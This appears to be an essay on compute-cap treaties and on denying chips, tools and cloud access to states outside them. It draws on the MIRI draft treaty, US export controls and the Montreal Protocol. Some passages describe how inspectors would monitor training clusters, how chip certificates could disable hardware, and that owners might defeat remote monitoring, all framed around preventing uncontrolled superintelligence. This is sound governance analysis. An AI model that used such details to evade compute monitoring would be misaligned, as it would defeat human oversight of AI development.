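# Denying chips to states outside an AI compute cap

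## Compute caps, outsiders and what suppliers can withhold

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing operations that a developer may use to train an AI model. Researchers who expect larger models to become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them have drafted agreements between states around such caps. No compute-cap treaty is in force, and any such treaty would probably begin with some states outside it. These non-parties would have no duty to keep the limit. The parties could respond with supply denial, which means refusing to sell or rent non-parties advanced chips, the tools to make them, or computing power. Evidence on how well that might work has to come from controls that governments built for other purposes, chiefly US restrictions on chip exports since 2022 and the rules that nuclear exporters have kept since 1974.

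States that keep a compute cap make large sacrifices. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their proposal would mean lost benefits from better AI, the end of the US technological lead, and losses for industry and financial markets. If the danger is real, the cap makes every country safer. A state outside the cap benefits from the lower risk without making these sacrifices, and can go on training larger models.

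A state outside the cap can do harm beyond the AI it trains. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research nonprofit, wrote the proposal and points out in a companion essay that firms in outside states have no compliance costs and can undercut firms inside. The firms that lose business then lobby their governments against joining. Each outside state also raises the cost of monitoring, which burdens small countries most.

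Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished two problems that lead states to make joint rules. In a coordination problem, states mainly want to avoid a clash and only need to settle on one rule, as drivers do with traffic lights. Breaking that rule immediately hurts whoever does it. In a collaboration problem, each state does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

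A compute cap fits the collaboration pattern. Suppose there are ten states, and each one that keeps the cap bears a burden of 4 and gives a safety benefit of 1 to all ten, itself included. If all ten keep it, each ends up with 6. If one leaves while nine stay, the one that leaves gets 9. If all ten leave, each gets zero. However many others keep the cap, a state gets 3 more by staying out than by keeping it. This incentive is why Stein thought that collaboration needs monitoring and some means of securing compliance. He also used "self-enforcing" in a narrow sense, for rules where the harm to a defector comes directly from defecting and does not depend on how others respond. Supply denial is not self-enforcing in this sense, because it is a response that somebody has to organize, pay for and keep going.

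The payoffs in the example depend on what governments believe. MIRI's researchers think a single uncontrolled superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), built anywhere, could kill everyone. A government that agreed would see nothing to gain from building one, and would mostly want assurance that others were holding back too. The free-rider problem comes from outsiders who doubt the danger or think they can manage it.

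### What the cap limits

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. (FLOP per second, which looks much the same on the page, measures how fast a chip works.) In the MIRI draft, published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues set three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a trillion trillion operations.
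- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and take place under monitoring.
- No cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents may operate outside a monitored facility.

The drafters deliberately set the cap below the frontier to leave room for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same number of operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that 50 to 100 existing models were above the cap in mid-2025.

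An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center chip from the US firm Nvidia that performs 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. The unit lets an inspector add up different makes of chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster rule doesn't affect hobbyists. The rule also links the cap to hardware, because sixteen H100s working in a faster 8-bit format, at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A developer with no more than sixteen could break the cap in theory, but slowly enough to make the attempt unattractive. Breaking it quickly takes many more chips, which a supplier can refuse to sell.

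The MIRI draft puts the United States and China together at the head of the coalition, so its outsiders are third countries. Most of the evidence, however, comes from US controls aimed mainly at China, which has its own chip industry and more engineers and money than almost any state that might stay outside a joint US-Chinese cap. Leaks in those controls therefore do not prove that a smaller outsider could evade a cap as well as China has evaded the controls. A cap without China also might not work as the draft intends.

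### What suppliers can withhold

The most direct thing suppliers can withhold is finished chips. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a review of US policy by a Washington think tank, attributes 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025 to Nvidia, 18 percent to Google and 11 percent to Amazon, with a small but growing share for China's Huawei. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of these chips. A refusal to sell takes effect slowly because an outsider keeps the chips it already owns, but AI chips are useful for only a few years.

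Tools and memory matter over a longer period, because an outsider needs them to make its own AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead the rest of the tool market. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need to work at full speed, comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). A country that obtains a working chip factory can make chips for many years, so the MIRI drafters are warier of selling tools than of selling chips, even between members.

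Remote access is the use of chips in another country's data center over a network. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. The suppliers are cloud companies and data-center owners, and there are far more of them, in far more countries, than makers of chips or tools. But they can cut off a customer within hours, whereas a chip is hard to recall after it is sold.

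Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips and two include controls on chipmaking equipment. Only one, the MIRI draft, addresses cloud access for non-parties, which its notes describe as an optional further step.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists what an agency would weigh for AI chips, including their technical specifications, the buyer's identity, the intended use and the quantity. Agencies often start with a presumption of approval or denial. Under a presumption of approval, the agency issues the licence unless something looks wrong. The MIRI draft adopts a presumption of denial for non-parties, which means the agency refuses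 the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides whether to license chip exports. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory abroad that uses certain American technology, software or equipment may need a US licence for what it makes. An AI chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC fabricates in Taiwan can fall under US rules without entering the United States, and it can need a new licence when its owner sends it on to another country. The rule works because chipmakers everywhere depend on American tools and design software, and because foreign firms and their governments have mostly tolerated it.

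Supplier states also have their own export licences. The Netherlands began requiring them for certain advanced chipmaking tools in September 2023, according to Caixin Global (2025). Al Ramiah and colleagues would build on this arrangement by having states agree on a common list of controlled goods, while each government continued to issue or refuse its own licences. Denying chips to states outside a compute cap would then require several governments to keep refusing licences, each with its own exporters' interests to consider.

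The main US steps so far are these:

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, and of tools for Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS adds the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment.
- April to December 2025: Washington halts sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allows them again three months later, and then agrees to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 there in return for a payment.
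- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to chips for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

Caixin Global gives dates for the 2023 and 2024 steps. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* covers the H20 reversal, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) covers the H200 decision. The policy was still in dispute in December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went through a Senate session that AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2026) called bruising.

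The 2022 and 2023 rules left memory largely unrestricted, and *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Chinese firms kept acquiring it in massive volumes. Memory thus remained available for two years after BIS acted on chips, and rental for four. A coalition that began by refusing only chips would likewise leave outsiders able to buy memory and rent compute.

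A treaty would also give outsiders time to stockpile chips, because governments would negotiate it over months or years, mostly in view of the states that meant to stay out. Export rules can take effect with less warning. BIS issued its early chip rules as "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has finished commenting, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a report by the US government's auditor, lists preventing stockpiling as one of the reasons.

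In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the one US attempt at a worldwide system, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

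### Containment and inducement

Denial can aim at containment, which leaves an outsider unable to exceed the cap, or at inducement, which makes staying outside worse than joining. In the example with ten states, an outsider was better off by 3. Inducement succeeds if the outsider loses more than 3 by going without chips, tools and rented computing power, even if it keeps enough hardware for a forbidden training run. Containment succeeds only if the outsider, whether or not it would rather join, lacks access to the hardware for that run.

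A fact that counts against one aim can therefore have little bearing on the other. A single smuggled cluster big enough for a training run above 10^24 FLOP defeats containment, but it does little to relieve a country whose hospitals, banks and software firms all want AI chips, so the pressure to join remains. Inducement, however, works only if the outsider believes that supply will resume once it signs. US controls have never offered China chips in exchange for a limit on training, so they are much better evidence about containment than about inducement.

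The MIRI Technical Governance Team holds that denying chips can contain states outside a compute cap, since a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step in making advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would reserve the best chips for participating states as a reward for joining. The American Action Forum is among the sceptics, who expect states to get around denial and its effect to fade over time. It concludes that smuggling, uneven enforcement among allies and technical adaptation mean export controls can slow a rival but not stop it.

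These positions partly overlap. MIRI's team wants rewards for joining as well as containment, and a sceptic can accept that denying chips delays outsiders. How much the delay matters depends on the aim. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, so a delay of only three or four years would be a failure of containment. But the prospect of three or four years without good chips might be enough to persuade a government to sign.

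## The case that denial can contain outsiders

Containing an outsider for decades is hard, and those who think a coalition could do it do not expect chip denial to be enough on its own. MIRI's essay on partial adoption combines denial with surveillance and the threat of force. An outsider with few chips can train only slowly, which gives the coalition time to find the project and stop it, by sanctions if possible and by sabotage or military action if not.

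### The argument about hardware

The essay's reasoning about hardware comes down to four premises:

1. Training a dangerous model takes a large number of specialized chips.
2. Very few firms can make those chips, and the coalition's members would control nearly all of them.
3. Members can keep the chips, and unsupervised time on them, away from outsiders.
4. The chips that outsiders already own wear out and become obsolete.

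If all four hold, an outsider's computing capacity falls year by year until the outsider can no longer finish a large training run in a reasonable time.

The first premise depends on how few chips a run above the cap needs and how fast better algorithms reduce that number. Evidence on the second comes from China's attempt to build its own chip industry and from the record of whether supplier governments act together. Evidence on the third comes from smuggling since 2022, the market in rented chips, and the history of the nuclear suppliers, which is the only record long enough to show how a policy of denial holds up over decades.

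The cap itself weakens the fourth premise. Chips become obsolete when better ones appear, but the MIRI draft would also ban research into faster AI chips, and its training limit is a fixed number. A chip that could help break that limit in the treaty's first year could still do so in its tenth, if it still ran. The premise therefore depends mostly on chips physically failing, which an outsider with a stockpile of spares could put off. The stock also shrinks only if more chips fail than arrive. If 10,000 fail each year and smugglers bring in another 10,000, the outsider's capacity stays the same. Scher and colleagues say much the same about unmonitored chips in general, that the risk comes from their absolute number, not their share of the world's total.

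### What the draft would do about non-parties

Under Article I of the draft treaty, only members may own or operate AI chips, or the plants that make them, where unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. A treaty does not ordinarily bind states that have not signed it, so this rule depends on what members do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members have no duty to enforce the ban against outsiders and need only assist, or not impede, reasonable measures by members that do. A member could therefore stay out of a campaign against an outsider, but it could not sell chips to that outsider.

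Article V covers the chips that members already have, an obvious source for smugglers. Within 120 days, each member must gather every cluster above the permitted size into declared sites. After that, it must update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement's inspections, must approve each move. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so nobody can write them off and repair them abroad.

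Article VI requires monitoring of new chips from the factory to the site where they will run. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The article also contains the presumption of denial for outsiders, and its controls go well beyond AI hardware. Members would need approval to sell an outsider any other "advanced" chip, defined as one made on a 28-nanometer process or finer, or the equipment to make one. That includes the kind of processor in an ordinary phone or laptop. Much of an outside state's electronics industry could therefore depend on the coalition's permission, which would put great pressure on the state to join but also give it a strong motive to build its own chip plants. If smuggling proved impossible to stop, the drafters' fallback would be to end all production of new AI chips.

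The draft lets outsiders keep renting chips in members' data centers, and relies on Article VII to stop them from using those chips for forbidden training. Inspectors would check what each declared cluster was doing by using cameras, taking power readings and rerunning work that its operator had declared. If they could not tell what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips in training exchange far more data than chips running a finished model, so a cluster with slow cables can serve users but cannot train a large model. Scher and colleagues think an owner could probably defeat the remote monitoring available today, so inspectors would need standing physical access. Outsiders who rent would then be under the same supervision as members, and containment would depend on how well inspectors could tell training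 from other work.

Under Article VIII's duty not to assist, members may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or provide controlled chips or tools for it. This is meant to cover cases such as a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. All three states would be responsible if they were all members. Within member states, officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how governments could check these bans, concentrates on signatory countries. The draft agreement gives inspectors no way to question a scientist who has settled outside those countries.

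The coalition would also have to find projects in countries that have not signed. Article X encourages members to spy on outsiders but does not oblige them to. The drafters thought an obligation unnecessary, since any government that feared superintelligence would be watching anyway. MIRI's essay also relies on inspections at 24 hours' notice, but outsiders have not agreed to admit inspectors. The coalition would have to depend on satellite images, electricity use, sales records and defectors, to whom members would offer asylum.

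These methods work well on big sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites they count on help from local authorities, which an outsider would not give. By their figures, a cluster of 1,000 could reach the cap in under twelve days, so an outsider might well exceed it before anyone noticed.

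### From sanctions to force

If denial fails, Article XII allows members to act against the project directly. They should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before resorting to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on the facilities. A member with credible evidence may act alone against either parties or non-parties. It must publish its reasons, keep the action proportionate and stop when the threat has gone.

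The draft's definitions widen this power by counting any AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorization as an attempt to build superintelligence. An outsider that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a translation model could therefore become a target for breaking a limit it had never accepted. The Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. It decides by consensus, so it could hardly rule against either of them.

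The drafters take their precedents mainly from Iran: UN sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. They also cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite heavy sanctions, and they admit that the penalties were not enough. A similar record would be inadequate for the draft's purpose because the drafters cannot accept even one failure.

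A member that leaves also becomes an outsider, and probably a better equipped one than any state that never joined. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking tools or make them permanently inoperable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) would instead let members withdraw in four months, because the quickest construction of a frontier data center so far took around that long. In its scenario, an outsider that used to be far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data center, so the members held at that limit are about to lose their lead. A long notice period leaves time to disarm a departing member, but it also holds the others to the cap while an outsider passes them. One successful outsider could therefore break up the coalition even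 if its model did no harm.

### The dangers MIRI lists

The essay on partial adoption sets out how non-parties could hurt the coalition, and proposes remedies:

| What a non-party might do | MIRI's remedy |
|---|---|
| Try to build superintelligence | Deny it chips and tools, then apply sanctions, and disable the project if they fail |
| Make a dash that tempts members to quit and race | Keep hardware outside the coalition scarce, and disarm members that leave |
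| Host secret research for a member | Ban assistance, place auditors in high-risk organizations, protect whistleblowers |
| Recruit members' AI researchers | Threaten arrest, discourage travel, fund safer work at home |
| Develop better algorithms or chips | Press it to stop, ban members from helping, tighten the limits |
| Train a model stronger than any that members have | Prevent the training; the essay offers no separate remedy |
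| Add to the cost of monitoring | Have the large founding states pay most of the early cost |
| Undercut members' firms | Ban imports of its AI services |

Chip scarcity helps with most of these threats. A researcher who moves abroad is less useful to an employer that has no chips to train models on, and a member gains little by hiding a project in a country without a large cluster. The best reason to put denial at the center of the plan is that it weakens several threats the coalition could not easily police one by one.

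Researchers are still a difficult case. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps some hundreds are critical to frontier work. With so few critical staff, members could feasibly keep track of them, but a handful of departures could give an outsider much of the knowledge it lacked.

Denying chips is least effective against better algorithms, which let an outsider do more with the chips it has. The Technical Body can immediately lower the training limit or the permitted cluster size, for up to 30 days before the Council must approve the change. But new limits bind only members, so an outsider with a more efficient method can ignore them. MIRI's team concedes that progress outside the coalition could, in the extreme case, cancel its hardware advantage, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years. The containment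 case depends heavily on that estimate, and the essay gives no calculation for it.

A model trained outside the coalition would be even harder to contain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, adds that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once an outsider had trained a dangerous model, refusing it more chips would do little to stop it from using the model or passing it on, so containment has to work before the training run finishes.

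### Why the United States and China must both be inside

Scher and colleagues want both the United States and China as founders because either one could defeat the cap from outside. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped and did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The two founders would also bring in other members. Most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, so few could withstand being shut out by both.

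Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could hardly sign a treaty alongside China as a separate state. Read literally, Article I would treat Taiwan as a non-party and forbid it to run its own plants. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but declares itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States.

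If the United States and China both join, the remaining outsiders look weak. Plan A, a rival design from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also starts with joint US-Chinese control of the chip supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It treats other countries' membership as desirable but not strictly necessary, because none of them could do much with AI. That supports MIRI's view of third countries, but catching up would be harder under Plan A, whose members keep training stronger models into the mid-2030s, leaving a country with few chips further behind. Under a fixed cap the members don't advance, so a weak outsider needs only to reach 10^24 FLOP to catch up.

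Barnett doubts that the two founders will always be able to get their allies to cooperate. Pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refuse, but not if they held enough untracked chips, and nobody knows how many that is. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast. If more governments stopped siding clearly with either Washington or Beijing, the founders would have to win over each of them separately. A war between the two founders would rule out the agreement.

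In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives a rough idea of what happens if one of the two stays out. In Gan's model, a leading country halts while a rival six months behind carries on. At first, 81 percent of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so the rival takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. These figures are illustrative and do not measure any real country, but they suggest that the leader could pause alone for about a year before the rival caught up. Slowing the rival's own research lengthens that time in the model, so denying it chips would still help delay it.

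Gan's model also shows that an agreement remains vulnerable even if both powers join. If chips keep accumulating during a joint pause and total computing power doubles every six months, the time a follower would need to catch up after breaking the agreement falls from 12 months to under six after two years. The MIRI draft would partly address this by letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

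If China stayed out, the coalition could still control most of the chip supply chain, as American and allied firms do now. But it would face a far stronger outsider than the draft was designed for. Military strikes, the last resort in Article XII, would lose most of their credibility as a threat, because striking Chinese data centers would risk war between nuclear powers. Denial might slow China down, but China makes its own AI chips, so it would no longer follow that an outsider's capacity must shrink.

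A coalition without the United States would be weaker still. Most AI chips are already in American data centers, and American firms design most new ones. The Netherlands could in principle withhold chipmaking machines, Taiwan fabrication and South Korea memory, but they would be acting against their main security partner. eva b, writing on the forum LessWrong, presents a plan for middle powers that might have to act without a superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and refuse AI services from states outside the coalition. The plan is mainly a form of inducement, since it is meant to press holdouts, including superpowers, into joining a system like MIRI's.

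## The case for supplying only states that join

A coalition can use chips as a reward by selling them only to states that accept the cap, in the hope that most governments will decide that joining is in their interest. Unlike containment, this approach can work even if some chips are smuggled.

### Chips in return for regulation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that article, parties may export nuclear material, and the equipment to process it, only under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar agency for AI would write safety rules for large training runs and check that governments enforced them. Only countries that passed this check could import the best AI chips in large quantities, though suppliers would reconsider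 a country that failed if it changed its practices.

The list of restricted goods is short. The best AI chips are less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a state outside the cap could keep buying phones, laptops and factory electronics. The MIRI draft would control far more. A short list puts less pressure on outsiders, but it gives them less reason to retaliate or build their own chip industries, and suppliers lose fewer sales.

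Suppliers would build the system in four steps. They would first give each chip an identity number and log its sales in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then record who was responsible for each chip at each stage, with random audits. In the third step they would add security features to the chips, such as one that makes a chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate. They would not withhold chips from states outside the agreement until the fourth step.

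The inducement relies heavily on the certificates, because without them a state could join, buy all the chips it wanted and leave. The proposal's other protection is that chips go out of date within a few years, or even months, so buyers have to keep coming back. MIRI's ban on research into faster chips would weaken that protection.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that member states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders cannot undercut them. Besides chips, the benefits might include cheap access to AI models, computing capacity set aside for running them, technical help or cash. O'Keefe sees these benefits partly as compensation for the burden of regulation, and warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep any chips or model files it had received. Access to a model in another member's data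 center avoids that problem, because the host can cut it off.

O'Keefe also thinks the plan would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the coalition. Other states that refused to join could then buy from China. If China offered chips half as useful as the coalition's with no conditions, those states would lose only half the benefit of the coalition's chips.

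Denying chips to states that don't join could also cause resentment. Critics have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfairly allows only some states to have a dangerous technology, and a chip agreement would invite the same complaint. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many AI chips, might object strongly to losing them for lack of a regulator. Both plans would still let members train ever larger models if they met the safety standards. A compute cap removes that option, so states need a bigger reward for joining.

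### How much evasion inducement can stand

In the illustrative example with ten states, keeping the cap places a burden of 4 on a state, and its own membership brings it 1 in added safety. Suppose that access to chips, tools and rented computing power is worth 5. The table includes only what the state's own decision changes, and treats the burden it avoids by staying out as a gain of 4.

| What happens | Outside the cap | Inside the cap | Better choice |
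|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers sell to everyone | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Stay out |
| Suppliers refuse outsiders, and nobody evades | 4 | 6 | Join |
| The outsider replaces 20 percent of the lost access | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 | Join |
| The outsider replaces 40 percent | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | Neither |
| The outsider replaces 60 percent | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 | Stay out |

A state gains by joining if the access it would lose as an outsider is worth more than 3. Denial therefore gives it a reason to join until smuggling, rental and domestically made chips replace about 40 percent of the lost access. That limit depends on how much the state values access. If access were worth 10, denial would still work with almost 70 percent replaced, but if it were worth less than 3, even complete denial would fail.

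These percentages are shares of value, which may differ from shares of the number of chips. Smuggled chips cost more and are harder to repair, so an outsider with 40 percent of the chips it wanted might get less than 40 percent of their value. But it would put its first chips to the most valuable uses, which raises that share. A government that cares mainly about its army and intelligence services might need very few chips.

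The table also assumes that a new member is certain to get its chips. If the outsider puts the chance at *p*, joining is worth 1 + 5*p*. With no evasion, *p* must be above 60 percent for joining to be the better choice. If the outsider can replace 20 percent of the lost access, *p* must be above 80 percent. Doubt about the reward weakens the incentive to join as much as smuggling does. After Washington's policy changes on the H20, a government might well want a firmer promise than an exporting country's current policy. A treaty could offer one by fixing a schedule of deliveries to new members.

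### What economists found about shutting out non-members

The size of the penalty also depends on who else has joined, a problem economists have studied for environmental treaties. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, modelled countries that trade with one another and share a global benefit, such as a stable climate. He found that a credible threat of trade sanctions could sustain full cooperation if the treaty had a minimum participation clause, under which it takes effect only after enough countries have joined. The clause spares the first few members from cutting themselves off from most of the world, and once the treaty takes effect, the countries outside it are the isolated ones. If the threat works, every country joins and none has to restrict trade.

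In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how large a penalty would be needed to get countries to join. Club members would keep a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. In one example with a carbon price of $25 a ton, the United States was $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club when there was no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside when the tariff was 4 percent.

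The penalty stopped working when members had to adopt too high a carbon price. A 3 percent tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation at $25 a ton, but even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region at $100. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 one. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and with few members left to charge it, staying out became even cheaper.

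A strict compute cap could fail in the same way, and a looser one that most states accepted might hold back more training in total. MIRI's drafters could hardly loosen the cap to gain members, since they cannot accept even one failure. Nordhaus's model has no catastrophic threshold, and he thought such a threshold would raise different problems for designing a club.

Chip denial has an advantage over tariffs because a few countries make nearly all of the essential goods. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all joined, the penalty would be almost complete however many others stayed out. But chip denial would be more expensive to impose than tariffs. In Nordhaus's example, the United States gains $36.7 billion a year from trade as a member because it collects tariffs from non-members. A ban on chip exports raises no revenue, and the exporter loses sales.

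That affects whether outsiders believe the threat. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) uses a dispute over steel as its model case. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. In Barrett's view, the threat worked because carrying it out would have hurt only the target. He warns that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe, and that countries may see a harsh penalty as illegitimate and respond with a trade war.

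If members of a compute cap believed that an outsider's training runs endangered them, they would have a security reason to carry out the threat to deny it chips, since selling to it would harm them directly. A supplier that had joined mainly to please Washington would be less willing to accept the lost sales.

Other models are less encouraging. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated an embargo in a world of two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and exposure to damage. Depending on how much the groups differed, the threat of an embargo could secure full membership or be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. Schneider and Hagen write in *Boon or Bane?* that most studies in favor of trade sanctions assume outsiders cannot retaliate.

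### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with a trade ban of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. UNEP's *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's text of the ban, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties in January 1993. Members also had to discourage the export of technology for making or using the chemicals, and could offer no new subsidies or credit for such exports. A country outside the protocol therefore lost its customers in member countries three years before it lost its suppliers there.

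About 150 states joined after the protocol took effect in 1989. When East Timor ratified it in 2009, it became the first environmental treaty to include every state. In *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, de Anzizu (2023) credits the trade ban for this. Barrett also considers the ban the main incentive to join and comply, and notes that members never had to impose it, as the 1997 model would predict. The threat was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out, since CFC production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty.

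But members gained in other ways too. After 1990 rich countries paid the compliance costs of developing ones through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries also had easier limits at first. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make and sell the substitutes, and the harm from ozone loss, mostly deaths from skin cancer, was large compared with the cost of preventing it. These incentives all applied at once, so it is hard to tell how many states joined because of the ban. The negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to attract members or to stop factories from moving. There is some separate evidence that trade matters. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalization went together with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments.

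On the scale used in the illustrative example, the ozone rules cost a state perhaps 1 or 2, and the fund paid part of that for the countries least able to afford it. A modest threat could then be enough to change a state's decision. The closest parallel in a compute cap would be for rich members to pay for monitoring and give poorer ones cheap access to permitted models, as O'Keefe suggests.

A black market in CFCs followed the phase-out. Rich countries had to stop before developing ones, so chemicals that were legal in one member country could end up in another where they were banned. Members now have to license all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, members invited one another in 2002 to report proven cases of illegal trade, and in 2019, after unexpected emissions of CFC-11,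 they encouraged action against illegal production as well. The smuggling undermined the phase-out, but it did not stop the remaining states from joining. A government could hardly rely on contraband to supply a whole refrigeration industry, and most would similarly doubt that they could run their banks and hospitals on smuggled chips.

### Whether trade law allows it

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally forbids members from discriminating against one another. The ozone negotiators asked a group of experts whether a ban on trade with non-parties would violate this rule. According to UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues* (1987), the experts provisionally concluded that the ban would fall under the GATT's exception for protecting human, animal or plant life or health, as long as it was not arbitrary or unjustifiable. Several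 thought the question of discrimination would not arise if the ban exempted non-parties that followed the protocol's rules.

The final text lets members trade with a state that has not joined if a meeting of the members finds that the state fully complies and the state has submitted data to show this. A chip treaty could copy this rule, and would then penalize states for exceeding the cap rather than for declining to sign. That would make the treaty's trade restrictions easier to defend in court, and it would also suit Taiwan, which could comply without signing.

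de Anzizu adds that restrictions on outsiders should mirror those among members, because otherwise they may count as protectionism. The ozone treaty met this test fairly easily, since members were giving up the same chemicals. In a chip treaty, members would go on buying chips that outsiders could not have. The coalition would need to show that it applied one condition to everybody, for example that AI chips may go only to sites open to inspectors. Governments could also rely on the GATT's separate exception for essential security interests, which is their usual defense of export controls.

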